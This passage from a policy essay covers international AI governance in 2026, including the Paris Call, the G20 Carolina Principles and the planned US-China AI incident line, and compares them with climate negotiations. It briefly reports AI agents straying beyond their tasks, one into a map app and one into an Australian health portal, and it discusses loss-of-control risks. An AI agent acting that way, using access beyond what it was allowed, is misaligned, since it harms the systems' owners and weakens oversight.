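and the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 4.9 points. The institutes could therefore report results nearly 10 points apart without either having made a mistake. If a treaty set a limit at 65 percent, one of them might clear the model while the other banned it. Governments need agreed methods and sample sizes before they can write such a limit, and the network is one of the few places where officials work on this.

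The institutes also kept working through the political changes of 2025. Britain and the United States removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names that year, and the network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A government that dislikes talk of AI safety can still take part in measurement. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) calls the network one of the most tangible policy innovations of the summit series and proposes linking it to the UN's scientific panel so that more countries have a say in what the institutes measure.

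The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* is more critical, arguing that governments keep producing principles while neglecting the institutions that would apply them, and that different testing methods make results hard to compare. It also calls for institutes to work on privacy, incident reporting and public oversight. The criticism about neglected institutions is fair, but these extra tasks could overload small institutes that have not yet agreed on how to test for the most serious dangers.

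Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and Japan also wants to host one. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), Macron supported Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's plan when they met in April, and the two agreed that international governance should promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Either host could take up the work left unfinished in Seoul, with more test results to draw on than the ministers had in 2024. The host would need to start early, because the institutes would have to agree on methods months before envoys began to discuss a threshold.

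### The Paris call of November 2026

Macron tried a smaller format on 9 November 2026, bringing together about 50 people, in Paris and by video, to discuss the risks of the most advanced models. The meeting followed talks between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June. It ended with a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety.

The leaders of Britain, Canada, Norway, the Netherlands, Finland, Japan, Bahrain and Sierra Leone took part, as did US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Macron wrote afterwards that he had secured commitments "from everyone", according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), but dpa-AFX's *KI-Risiken* lists only six governments that signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United States are not among them. The list of participants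 included no official EU representative, although the EU makes many of the rules on AI for three of the six signatories.

Executives from seven companies took part, and the French presidency announced that the companies had signed too. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Their signatures partly make up for Washington's absence, because American developers made promises that their government did not. In Paris the companies signed the same text as the governments, whereas their safety commitments in Seoul were in a document separate from the ministers' statement.

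ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) sets out the main commitments from the presidency's communiqué:

- Governments, developers and researchers will create a common framework for evaluating models, using the work of the network of institutes. It will cover cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control.
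- Signatories will publish evaluation results that are not sensitive, in standard formats and in one public repository.
- They will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.
- Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers.
- Developers will disclose the known capabilities, limits and risks of their models, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and build in ways to interrupt them.
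- Policymakers will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

On paper, this is much closer to what a frontier agreement needs than the 2025 Paris statement was. It includes the incident reports that Bengio and OpenAI's Sam Altman requested at the Security Council in September, and its whistleblower channels resemble part of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

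Libnanews points out that the communiqué set no timetable for these promises and no sanctions for failing to keep them. Anyone will be able to check whether the public repository exists and which companies have put results in it, but outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether a company can interrupt its own model. The promise to study a cooperation mechanism is the weakest, since signatories could keep it by holding one meeting. Companies and governments may also disagree about which results are too sensitive to publish, and the most worrying results are the most likely to stay secret.

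Not all the leaders who attended without signing rejected the aims. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and said he would put AI at the forefront when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Takaichi supported more exchanges on assessing risks but stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. A facilitator might therefore begin with a shared format for results that leaves each government to choose how to supervise companies. The call remains open, so Britain or Japan could still join.

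### The Carolina Principles

The United States had shown two months earlier that it would promote its own international text. G20 technology ministers accepted the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies on 2 September 2026 at a meeting the United States hosted in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that all members agreed, including China and Russia, and calls this a rare sign of cooperation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the agreement had taken an "enormous amount of work".

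"All members" may be a slight exaggeration. The principles were issued in the name of "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", and the United States had announced in 2025 that it would not invite South Africa, a G20 member, to the group's meetings during its presidency. A host can make unanimity easier to reach by choosing whom to invite.

The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains 24 aims in three groups, on research, commercialisation and adoption. Ministers aim to fund basic research, let companies test products under relaxed rules, and regulate only where existing law leaves a gap. They also aim to consider what society loses when it adopts a technology late. The principles call on members to develop their own policies, "preserve national sovereignty" and apply the text flexibly. The text does not contain the words "artificial intelligence",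 "frontier" or "safety".

The American hosts seem to have compromised somewhat. According to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios planned, in his prepared remarks, to ask members to take a hands-off approach and "reserve new regulation for novel considerations". The final text keeps that idea but also recognises regulation by sector, national legal frameworks and fundamental freedoms. Business Standard reports that the principles tell governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, but the published text contains no such instruction. G20 ministers also adopted a longer statement supporting "human-centric" innovation and protecting people from risks. The EU had sought "human-centric" in a title at the UN's Global Dialogue, so including it here may have been a concession to Europe.

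The EU joined with reservations. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, supported innovation but warned about recent attacks by uncontrolled models and insisted on close international coordination. Altman and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also said at the meeting that international standards and oversight were needed. The principles contain nothing specific on attacks or on oversight of frontier models.

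Ministers probably reached unanimity largely because members could comply without changing a law, revealing a test result or limiting a company. The text's emphasis on sovereignty also suited Russia, China and the United States, none of which wants outsiders to control its AI.

But low demands can't be the whole explanation. The Paris statement of 2025 also required very little, and the United States refused it. Russia's draft in the General Assembly was non-binding, and 57 states voted against it. Governments seem to consider what kind of governance a text supports as well as what it requires of them. The Carolina Principles focus on national policy, which every government already controls, while the Paris statement and the Russian draft both endorsed a role for the UN.

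As of early December 2026, only ministers had approved the Carolina Principles. G20 leaders are due to consider them at their summit in Doral, Florida, in the middle of the month. Even if the leaders adopt them, the governments that signed the Paris call could still carry it out, because the principles do not forbid voluntary testing or incident reports. However, a government that prefers to do neither could cite the principles as support.

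### Whether texts without legal force matter

The day after the Paris call, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published the third of its five-yearly reports. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the panel of researchers that wrote it, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The report's 12 main conclusions include that AI governance is fragmented, that governments increasingly treat it as a matter of national security, and that they agree on little about its direction, according to Smith's *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (2026).

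The panel was particularly critical of the summits. Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), citing Japan's Yomiuri newspaper, reports the panel's view that declarations since Bletchley have had no legal force or effect on conduct, and that discussion has moved from safety to economic benefits. The panel also blamed the United States and China for treating AI as a race they must win, and thought rules would be possible only if the two cooperated. beppegrillo.it's *L’intelligenza artificiale corre più veloce dei governi”, l’allarme di Stanford* reports the panel's finding that summits and declarations have brought little progress on legally binding commitments.

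The panel is right that these declarations have no legal force, though they were never meant to have any. Its account of a shift towards economics also fits the move from Bletchley to Paris, and the Carolina Principles are a clear example. Its claim that the declarations changed nothing is less convincing. Before Seoul, only a few companies had published a policy on dangerous capabilities, and about a dozen did so afterwards. Some might have done so anyway as their models improved and governments paid more attention, but publicly promising to do it in time for a summit probably made them act sooner.

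Defenders of opt-in texts reply that voluntary practice often comes before law. In September 2025, 16 months after the Seoul summit, California passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Legislators could ask for such frameworks more easily because companies were already writing them. The Council of Europe's AI convention takes its definition of an AI system from non-binding work by the OECD.

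The trade in hazardous chemicals offers a closer precedent. In 1989 two UN bodies introduced a voluntary procedure under which exporters would not ship certain banned or restricted chemicals to a country that had refused them. Governments tried it for several years, learned what the notices had to contain, and made the procedure binding in the Rotterdam Convention of 1998. The repository and incident reports in the Paris call could develop the same way if signatories use them and correct what doesn't work.

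The chemicals case has limits as a model for frontier AI. Exporters gave up some sales, whereas a government that restricts its own models may fear losing a military lead. The voluntary stage also took nine years, and the convention entered into force later still, in 2004. Most declarations never become treaties. Signatories of the Paris call could improve its chances of becoming one by setting deadlines, which it lacks. They might agree to publish the first test results and exchange reports on one past incident before the Geneva summit, which would show early on whether any of them intend to keep their promises.

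## The United States and China: talks between rivals

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris call, although their companies make the world's most powerful models. Since May 2026 the two governments have discussed AI safety directly, and nobody from a third country is known to have chaired or facilitated the talks. By late November they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and create a line for reporting incidents, but had published very little about how either would work.

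### From Beijing to Shenzhen

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the US government issued no parallel statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the visit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. In China, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the leaders with a more pragmatic approach to AI, but the US Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argued that they had left AI and advanced chips "outside the room" when they created new bodies to manage trade.

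US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York on 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that they had "formalized" the dialogue and would meet again in Shenzhen in two months, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. He had also proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. The next day, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal, and that the negotiators had kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

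China accepted the idea within the week. Xi spent three days in Washington, and after the summit on 25 September both governments published similar accounts of their agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote that they would "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and hold a China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House described the same two results but called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and said the leaders had agreed to use that name, though the foreign ministry still wrote "AI". The two governments also promised to work faster on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

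Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Bessent had said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. But the public accounts of the meeting contain no testing method, no definition of an incident and no date for opening the line.

### What the two governments put in writing

The best-known result of the Shenzhen meeting comes from a CNBC interview on 20 November, in which Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That sentence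 describes Xi's proposal but does not mention armed forces or give Trump's answer.

| Point | In writing | Aloud |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Both governments, September | Bessent |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September | Bessent |
| AI should remain under human control | China, as Xi's proposal, November | Xi |
| Humans take part in military decisions | No known text | Bessent |
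| "Minimum guardrails" | No known text | Trump |

Bessent also gave two versions of the military understanding in the same interview. In one, humans take part in any military decision that AI makes. In the other, a human is involved in launching any "major military operation". A general who orders an offensive and lets drones pick every target would satisfy the narrower second version but break the first. Governments have argued for years over this kind of difference in the talks on autonomous weapons.

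The phrase "minimum guardrails" is vaguer still. Trump used it in an NBC interview on the day of the meeting and added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). On 19 November he had said that he would not allow strong regulations to suppress the technology. It would be unwise to infer a policy from any of these remarks.

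Oral understandings have some value because leaders can reach one in an hour, without asking their ministries to clear each word, and may behave more carefully afterwards. But a Chinese general can't treat Bessent's television remarks as an order, and the next US administration could deny that anything was agreed. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That understanding is much narrower than the one Bessent described, but the White House published it in a readout. A modest next step would be for both governments to publish the same sentence about military decisions. If they couldn't agree on one, that would show that the understanding was less firm than Bessent suggested.

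### The incident line

For the line to work, the two governments have to agree on what triggers a notice, who receives it and what the receiver does next. None of this is public. Bessent said in September that officials would next define protocols for uncontrollable agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Besides these categories of danger, an official on duty would need to know how serious a case must be to trigger a notice. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash.

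A real case shows how hard it is to decide which incidents governments should have to report. In October a team of investigators with roots in California reported that agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had been seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division acknowledged some "unintended web-browsing behavior" but found no evidence of deliberate targeting, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). A rule that covered every agent that strayed onto a foreign website would include this case, along with many trivial ones. If governments had to report only serious damage to national security, this case would be excluded, and they might not use the line until an attack was well under way.

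EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. So far the two countries have relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to sources cited in a Reuters report carried by VOA (2026). Officials such as a Treasury secretary or a vice premier cannot read an agent's logs and explain what it is doing.

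Reuters reported in mid-November that the mechanism was not yet operational. The main reason is probably that officials can't run the line until someone settles the open questions about triggers and staff. After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* said the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" such a mechanism, which is weaker than the promise in September to establish one. Neither government is known to have announced since then that the line is open.

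The delay is not long by Cold War standards. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline on 20 June 1963 and had it working on 30 August, 71 days later. The same interval after the US-China announcement would end on 5 December 2026. But the 1963 agreement had an annex specifying the equipment and cable route, so engineers knew what to build, while American and Chinese officials announced their line before working out the details.

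Even a working line might not calm anyone. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, supported the idea but said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why this is hard. Suppose Washington finds Chinese agents in an American power company and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing sent them. Beijing then calls to say that it was an accident. If Beijing would make that call 90 percent of the time after a real accident, and always after a deliberate attack, the chance of an attack given the call is

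(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 32 percent

The call alone reassures nobody, because an attacker would make it too. Suppose Beijing also hands over the agents' logs and shuts the agents down at a time Washington chooses, and that only one attacker in ten would do both. The chance of an attack then falls to about 5 percent. How much the caller will show therefore matters more than how quickly it calls, but competition makes both countries reluctant to show much.

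### Talking while competing

Both governments want to lead in AI. "We must stay ahead," Bessent said in the interview where he described the understanding on military decisions. Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". In 2017, China's government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also objects to measures that would stop the country catching up.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on AI chips. The United States already restricted direct sales to China, but Chinese companies could still use the chips by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The measures are meant to close this gap. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that China was ordering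 few of them because it was building its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

These controls make inspection harder to accept. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each country would register where its chips are. If Beijing listed the foreign data centres its companies rent, it would give the Commerce Department a list of places to cut off. The negotiators could not offer the exchange of chips for inspections described earlier, because they had kept export controls out of the New York talks.

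American companies have their own reasons to refuse inspectors. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, a technique called distillation. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that China called the charge "groundless". Some Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it. According to Asia Society, officials in Washington can easily take this as a request for sensitive technology.

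Competition also discourages governments from reporting incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". A government would have a similar fear. It gains from reporting an incident only if

p × H > D

where p is the chance that the rival would otherwise discover the incident and take it for an attack, H is the harm from that mistake, and D is the cost of disclosure. In an invented case with H at 100 and D at 5, a government would report when p was above 5 percent. If it expected the rival to use the report to justify new chip controls, D might rise to 20, and p would then have to exceed 20 percent. Near misses inside a laboratory would suffer most. A rival would hardly ever discover them, so p is close to zero and a government would keep them secret, although they may be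 the incidents from which the other side could learn most. The two governments could lower D by promising not to use a notice as grounds for sanctions, much as some airlines do not punish pilots who report their own mistakes.

On 15 November the United States also announced a declaration on AI supply chains, signed with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories promise to act together against "economic coercion" and the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. They also want to protect the ports, power systems and networks on which the supply chains depend. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in the field, in VOA's paraphrase. Because of the declaration, details that China gave an inspector from any of the ten signatories might help all of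 them enforce restrictions on it.

The Shenzhen summit went ahead despite the new chip measures, which China did not mention in its readout. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks on AI. This seems right for talks, which require a leader to give up very little, but the same confidence gives him no reason to accept a limit that would let China catch up. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

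### Who could act as a go-between

Bessent and He Lifeng have so far acted as facilitators, though neither is neutral. They can reach their presidents quickly, and because both also handle trade, they could in principle link AI to tariffs or chips. But each represents his own country. If Bessent drafts a compromise, He Lifeng has to wonder what the United States would gain from it, and neither man can safely tell the other the least he would accept. They may also neglect AI whenever tariffs become urgent, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

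Experts who don't represent their governments can speak more freely than officials, in meetings that diplomats call "track II". At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held in Britain, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024, leading Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed statements with Western colleagues. The Beijing statement set out red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an organisation that connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers, published a framework for managing frontier risks.

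The experts have produced shared language, a risk framework and personal contacts, but no government agreement on frontier AI can clearly be traced to their work. Asia Society writes that US officials, including those who test models, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community. This may be part of the reason. Asia Society still considers these experts the most likely source of the technical knowledge and trust that an official channel would need.

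*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, gives practical advice on running such meetings. A facilitator should point out when participants are talking past each other, supply technical facts that some of them lack, and split a deadlocked group into smaller ones. Facilitators should also be open about why they took the role, because participants who discover a hidden motive will stop trusting them. Participants should be free to use what they learn but should not reveal who said it. Guest and colleagues recommend steering discussions away from military uses, which encourage people to think about winning, and from technical details that could help a rival build stronger models.

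They also suggest inviting people from other countries, so that the meeting feels less like a contest between two sides, and writing a shared glossary. The glossary would be useful because the two governments use different names for AI.

Much of this advice comes from the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. Organisers encouraged them to see themselves as scientists first, which helped a little to preserve goodwill when relations were bad. But Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans thought too friendly to communism. President Lyndon Johnson's administration kept its distance for fear of political attacks. American researchers who meet Chinese colleagues today run a similar risk. Guest and colleagues admit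 that they had little direct experience of AI safety dialogues and some of their advice would not suit talks between governments. Confidentiality, for example, helps scientists speak frankly but makes it harder for citizens to hold officials to account.

A third state could also help, at least as a host. In 2023 Guest and colleagues named Singapore and Switzerland as relatively neutral places with fairly good relations with both countries. Singapore has since signed the supply-chain declaration, so Beijing may trust it a little less on this subject. Switzerland has not signed it and plans to host the next AI summit. It could offer rooms, technical staff and a draft text. But unlike Carter at Camp David, it has no aid or security guarantees to offer that either government needs, so it could do little more than carry proposals between them.

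Russia has joined some of the discussions as a party. Before the Shenzhen meeting, American, Chinese and Russian officials discussed the role of AI in nuclear command and a possible joint statement against nuclear war, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the news site Zerkalo.az. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had talked about nuclear weapons, but Frudd's account of his remarks does not mention a joint statement. Including Russia makes sense for talks on nuclear command, where it is a leading power, but less sense for talks on frontier models, where it would gain a veto without bringing a leading developer.

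### Agencies or leaders

Asia Society argues that goodwill between the presidents will achieve little until each government has agencies that can test models, set thresholds and follow up. It says both countries have what it calls an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who understand frontier models are not the people with power.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows the most about testing. It has voluntary agreements to evaluate models from five leading developers, but it can't stop a release. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations for a time. The National Security Agency has far more influence, but Beijing would hardly welcome an intelligence agency as its partner in a safety dialogue. An executive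 order in June created a classified process for assessing models' cyber capabilities. Developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before release.

In China, the Cyberspace Administration controls online content and the registration of AI services, other ministries handle industry, planning and policing, and the armed forces have their own channels, but none of them specialises in frontier risk. The nearest Chinese equivalent of CAISI is CnAISDA, a network of institutes that does not test models itself, although some members do. One of those members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on a US export blacklist since 2025, so American officials would find it awkward to work with.

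Officials from the two countries held a first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent diplomats and White House staff, and China sent officials from its foreign ministry's department for North America. The dialogue did not continue after the US administration changed. Asia Society blames the lack of a technical institution behind it, and concludes that leaders' endorsement alone "produces a channel, not a process". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University made a related point after Shenzhen, telling The Straits Times that summits become valuable once they reduce the need for presidents to settle every dispute.

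One failed dialogue is weak evidence, though. The Trump administration dropped many of its predecessor's projects, including some with strong agencies behind them, and might have ended the Geneva talks in any case. Leaders also create agencies, and if Trump and Xi told their governments to staff an incident line by January, officials would probably find the people. The instability at CAISI came from the White House, so steadier political support would have helped it more than better organisation. Agencies and leaders need each other, but the incident line fits Asia Society's account well, because two months after the presidents endorsed it in September, nobody could say who would answer it.

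Asia Society expects the work to begin with dangers both governments already recognise and to take at least one to two years. It suggests nuclear, biological and chemical misuse may be easier to discuss than cyberattacks, because neither country wants other groups to gain such weapons. Hacking is harder to discuss because each country accuses or suspects the other of it. The US Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024, and a Chinese safety framework from September 2025 covers the same kinds of misuse. Specialists from the two countries could compare how they test for one danger without handing over a model.

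### Whether two countries should go first

Many people who want a global agreement think the United States and China have to settle the main terms first. Both treaty proposals described earlier require them to join. It is also easier for two parties to agree than for 128. If each of the two had only a 60 percent chance of accepting a text, independently of the other, there would be a 36 percent chance that both accepted, compared with the 28 percent calculated earlier for 128 parties that are each 99 percent likely to accept. The US government, which rejects global governance of AI at the UN, is also willing to talk to Beijing.

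The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how two rivals can give other governments a text to work on. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the disarmament committee in Geneva, and in August 1967, during the Vietnam War, they submitted identical drafts. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. Other governments then won changes, including a stronger commitment to negotiate on disarmament, before the treaty opened for signature in July 1968.

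The same treaty shows why other states object to being left until later. It let five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbade them to all other members. India considered this discriminatory and never signed. A US-China agreement on AI could likewise preserve the current order. The two governments might restrict who can train models beyond a level their own companies have already passed, or decide between themselves which countries receive chips. Governments that saw only the finished text could change very little without reopening the bargain. In Barbados, Prime Minister Mottley had complained about this kind of exclusion.

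China has some reason to share the objection in public. It promotes the UN and its own organisation in Shanghai as the places to discuss AI, and many of the developing countries it courts would dislike a private deal between Beijing and Washington. Beijing may therefore want to keep the bilateral talks narrow, which also suits an American administration that does not want binding rules.

Which countries need to take part probably depends on the subject. Limits on training would have to begin with the countries that could exceed them. Incident reports concern every country, because an agent can enter a computer anywhere. A direct line between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia about the OpenAI agent on its health statistics portal. If the two governments agree on a form for incident notices, they could publish the blank form for other countries to use without giving them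 access to the line.

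## Climate talks from Copenhagen to Paris

An agreement among the largest powers doesn't guarantee that other countries will accept it. At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, the United States and China settled a text with about two dozen other governments, but the full conference declined to adopt it. The members of the UN climate convention decide by consensus because they have never agreed on a voting rule. On the opening day in Copenhagen, Papua New Guinea proposed allowing decisions by a two-thirds majority, but the members didn't reach consensus on the proposal. Six years later in Paris, governments adopted a treaty built on many of the ideas in the Copenhagen text.

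### Copenhagen: a text from the host and a deal among leaders

By late 2009 the main draft had reached nearly 200 pages, with thousands of brackets. *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009), from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, calls it the most complex document in the convention's history. Presidents and prime ministers could hardly negotiate from it, so the Danish hosts wrote their own text. They reportedly showed it to selected countries in November, and an apparent early draft leaked to *The Guardian* in the first week of the conference. Several groups of countries began writing rival texts.

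On 16 December, with leaders already arriving, the Danish presidency announced that it would table two texts based on the delegations' drafts. China's delegate replied that the presidency could not "put forward text from the sky". The dispute took up a whole day, and a plenary planned for 1 pm opened at 10 pm. The hosts then dropped the idea, which some negotiators regretted because it left leaders without a clean text to work from. Tabling a chair's text is a normal way to break a deadlock, but the Danes had prepared theirs in private, shown it to only some governments and announced it with three days left.

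On 18 December leaders from 25 to 30 countries met privately and wrote the Copenhagen Accord. It set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C and let each country list its own target or actions. Developed countries also promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for poorer countries by 2020. US President Barack Obama announced the deal before flying home, and many delegates first learned of it from the internet. *Copenhagen ends by only “noting” an Accord after much wrangling* (Khor, 2009) blames the disarray on this secretive meeting, which many developing countries considered undemocratic.

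Danish Prime Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen, who had taken over as president of the conference two days earlier, presented the Accord to the plenary at 3 am and gave delegates an hour to consider it. Tuvalu, Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan spoke against it. Some of their objections were substantive, since the Accord contained no binding cuts and the small islands wanted warming limited to 1.5°C. But the speakers for the small island states, the least developed countries and the African Group all asked the conference to adopt it. The American delegate counted "five or six" opponents, which is about 3 percent of the convention's 194 members.

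Britain suggested adopting the Accord and recording the names of those who objected. Rasmussen concluded that the consensus rule did not allow this. After UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon joined consultations on the floor, the conference agreed to "take note" of the Accord, acknowledging it without approving it. Governments could then add their names, and more than 140 did, so the Accord became something like an opt-in declaration. The climate fund it promised had no clear legal basis until the conference provided one a year later.

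### Cancún: consensus over one objection

Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, presided over the next conference, in Cancún in December 2010. She assured delegations that Mexico had no secret draft text, kept her meetings open and asked pairs of ministers from richer and poorer countries to consult on the hardest questions. The compromise she presented on the last day contained much that governments had refused to adopt in Copenhagen. Milkoreit notes in *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* that the Cancún decisions expanded on most of the Copenhagen Accord's substance.

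Bolivia's ambassador, Pablo Solón, objected in the final plenary that the text would permit dangerous warming and that there was no consensus without Bolivia. Espinosa answered that consensus did not mean unanimity or give one delegation a veto. She said the record would show Bolivia's position and brought down the gavel.

Bolivia had a good legal argument, because on the usual definition a formal objection prevents consensus. Espinosa's ruling stood because no other delegation supported Bolivia. Rasmussen could have tried the same ruling a year earlier, but he faced half a dozen opponents and had much less goodwill from delegates.

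It also matters who is objecting. At the 2012 Doha conference, the president hurried decisions through while Russia was trying to object. The following June, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine refused to accept the agenda of one of the convention's standing bodies, so that body lost its entire two-week session.

### How the Paris text grew and shrank

In 2011 governments instructed a working group to write an agreement with legal force, "applicable to all Parties", by 2015. Two years later they invited every country to prepare its own climate pledge. More than 180 had done so by the end of the Paris conference, so delegations there could negotiate the rules for making, reporting and renewing pledges, and the money for poorer countries, instead of how much each country would cut.

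Ahmed Djoghlaf of Algeria and Daniel Reifsnyder of the United States co-chaired the working group. The lengths below are approximate and include the decision that accompanied the agreement.

| Date in 2015 | Version | Length |
|---|---|---|
| February | Delegations' proposals, collected in Geneva | Nearly 90 pages |
| Early October | The co-chairs' short draft | 20 pages |
| 23 October | The same draft after delegations had added to it | More than 50 pages |
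| 5 December | The working group's final draft | 48 pages, over 900 brackets |
| 9 December | The French presidency's first draft | 29 pages, under 400 brackets |
| 10 December | The presidency's second draft | 27 pages, about 50 brackets |
| 12 December | The final text | About 30 pages, no brackets |

The co-chairs did much of this work between sessions. In the summer they rearranged the long draft by subject, at the delegations' request. Their October draft cut it too far for many developing countries, so the co-chairs let delegations put back their "must-haves", and the text more than doubled within three weeks. The additions gave delegations a draft they recognised as their own, unlike the Danish text, though the longer draft looked like a step backwards. When the working group finished in December, Australia, speaking for a group of developed countries, called the text "party-owned",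 according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2015).

In Copenhagen, leaders had arrived for the last few days of the talks. In Paris, more than 150 came on the first full day, spoke in support of an agreement and left the drafting to others. During the first week, ten small groups, each with two co-facilitators, worked on the articles. The facilitators kept their own compromise wording in a separate document, as the chair of the autonomous weapons talks did in 2026. On 4 December, delegations chose to continue from the version that included the compromises. The co-chairs attached a note listing what delegations thought was missing.

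French Foreign Minister Laurent Fabius, the conference's president, took charge on 5 December. He asked ministers from other countries to facilitate talks on one issue each, in meetings called indabas, a Zulu word for a gathering to discuss something important. For example, Gabon and Germany handled support for poorer countries, and Gambia and Britain handled long-term goals. He also put ministers from Bolivia and Sweden in charge of adaptation, and Claudia Salerno of Venezuela in charge of the preamble. Bolivia and Venezuela had led the opposition in Copenhagen. Whatever Fabius intended, their governments would have found it harder to call the Paris process secretive while helping to run it.

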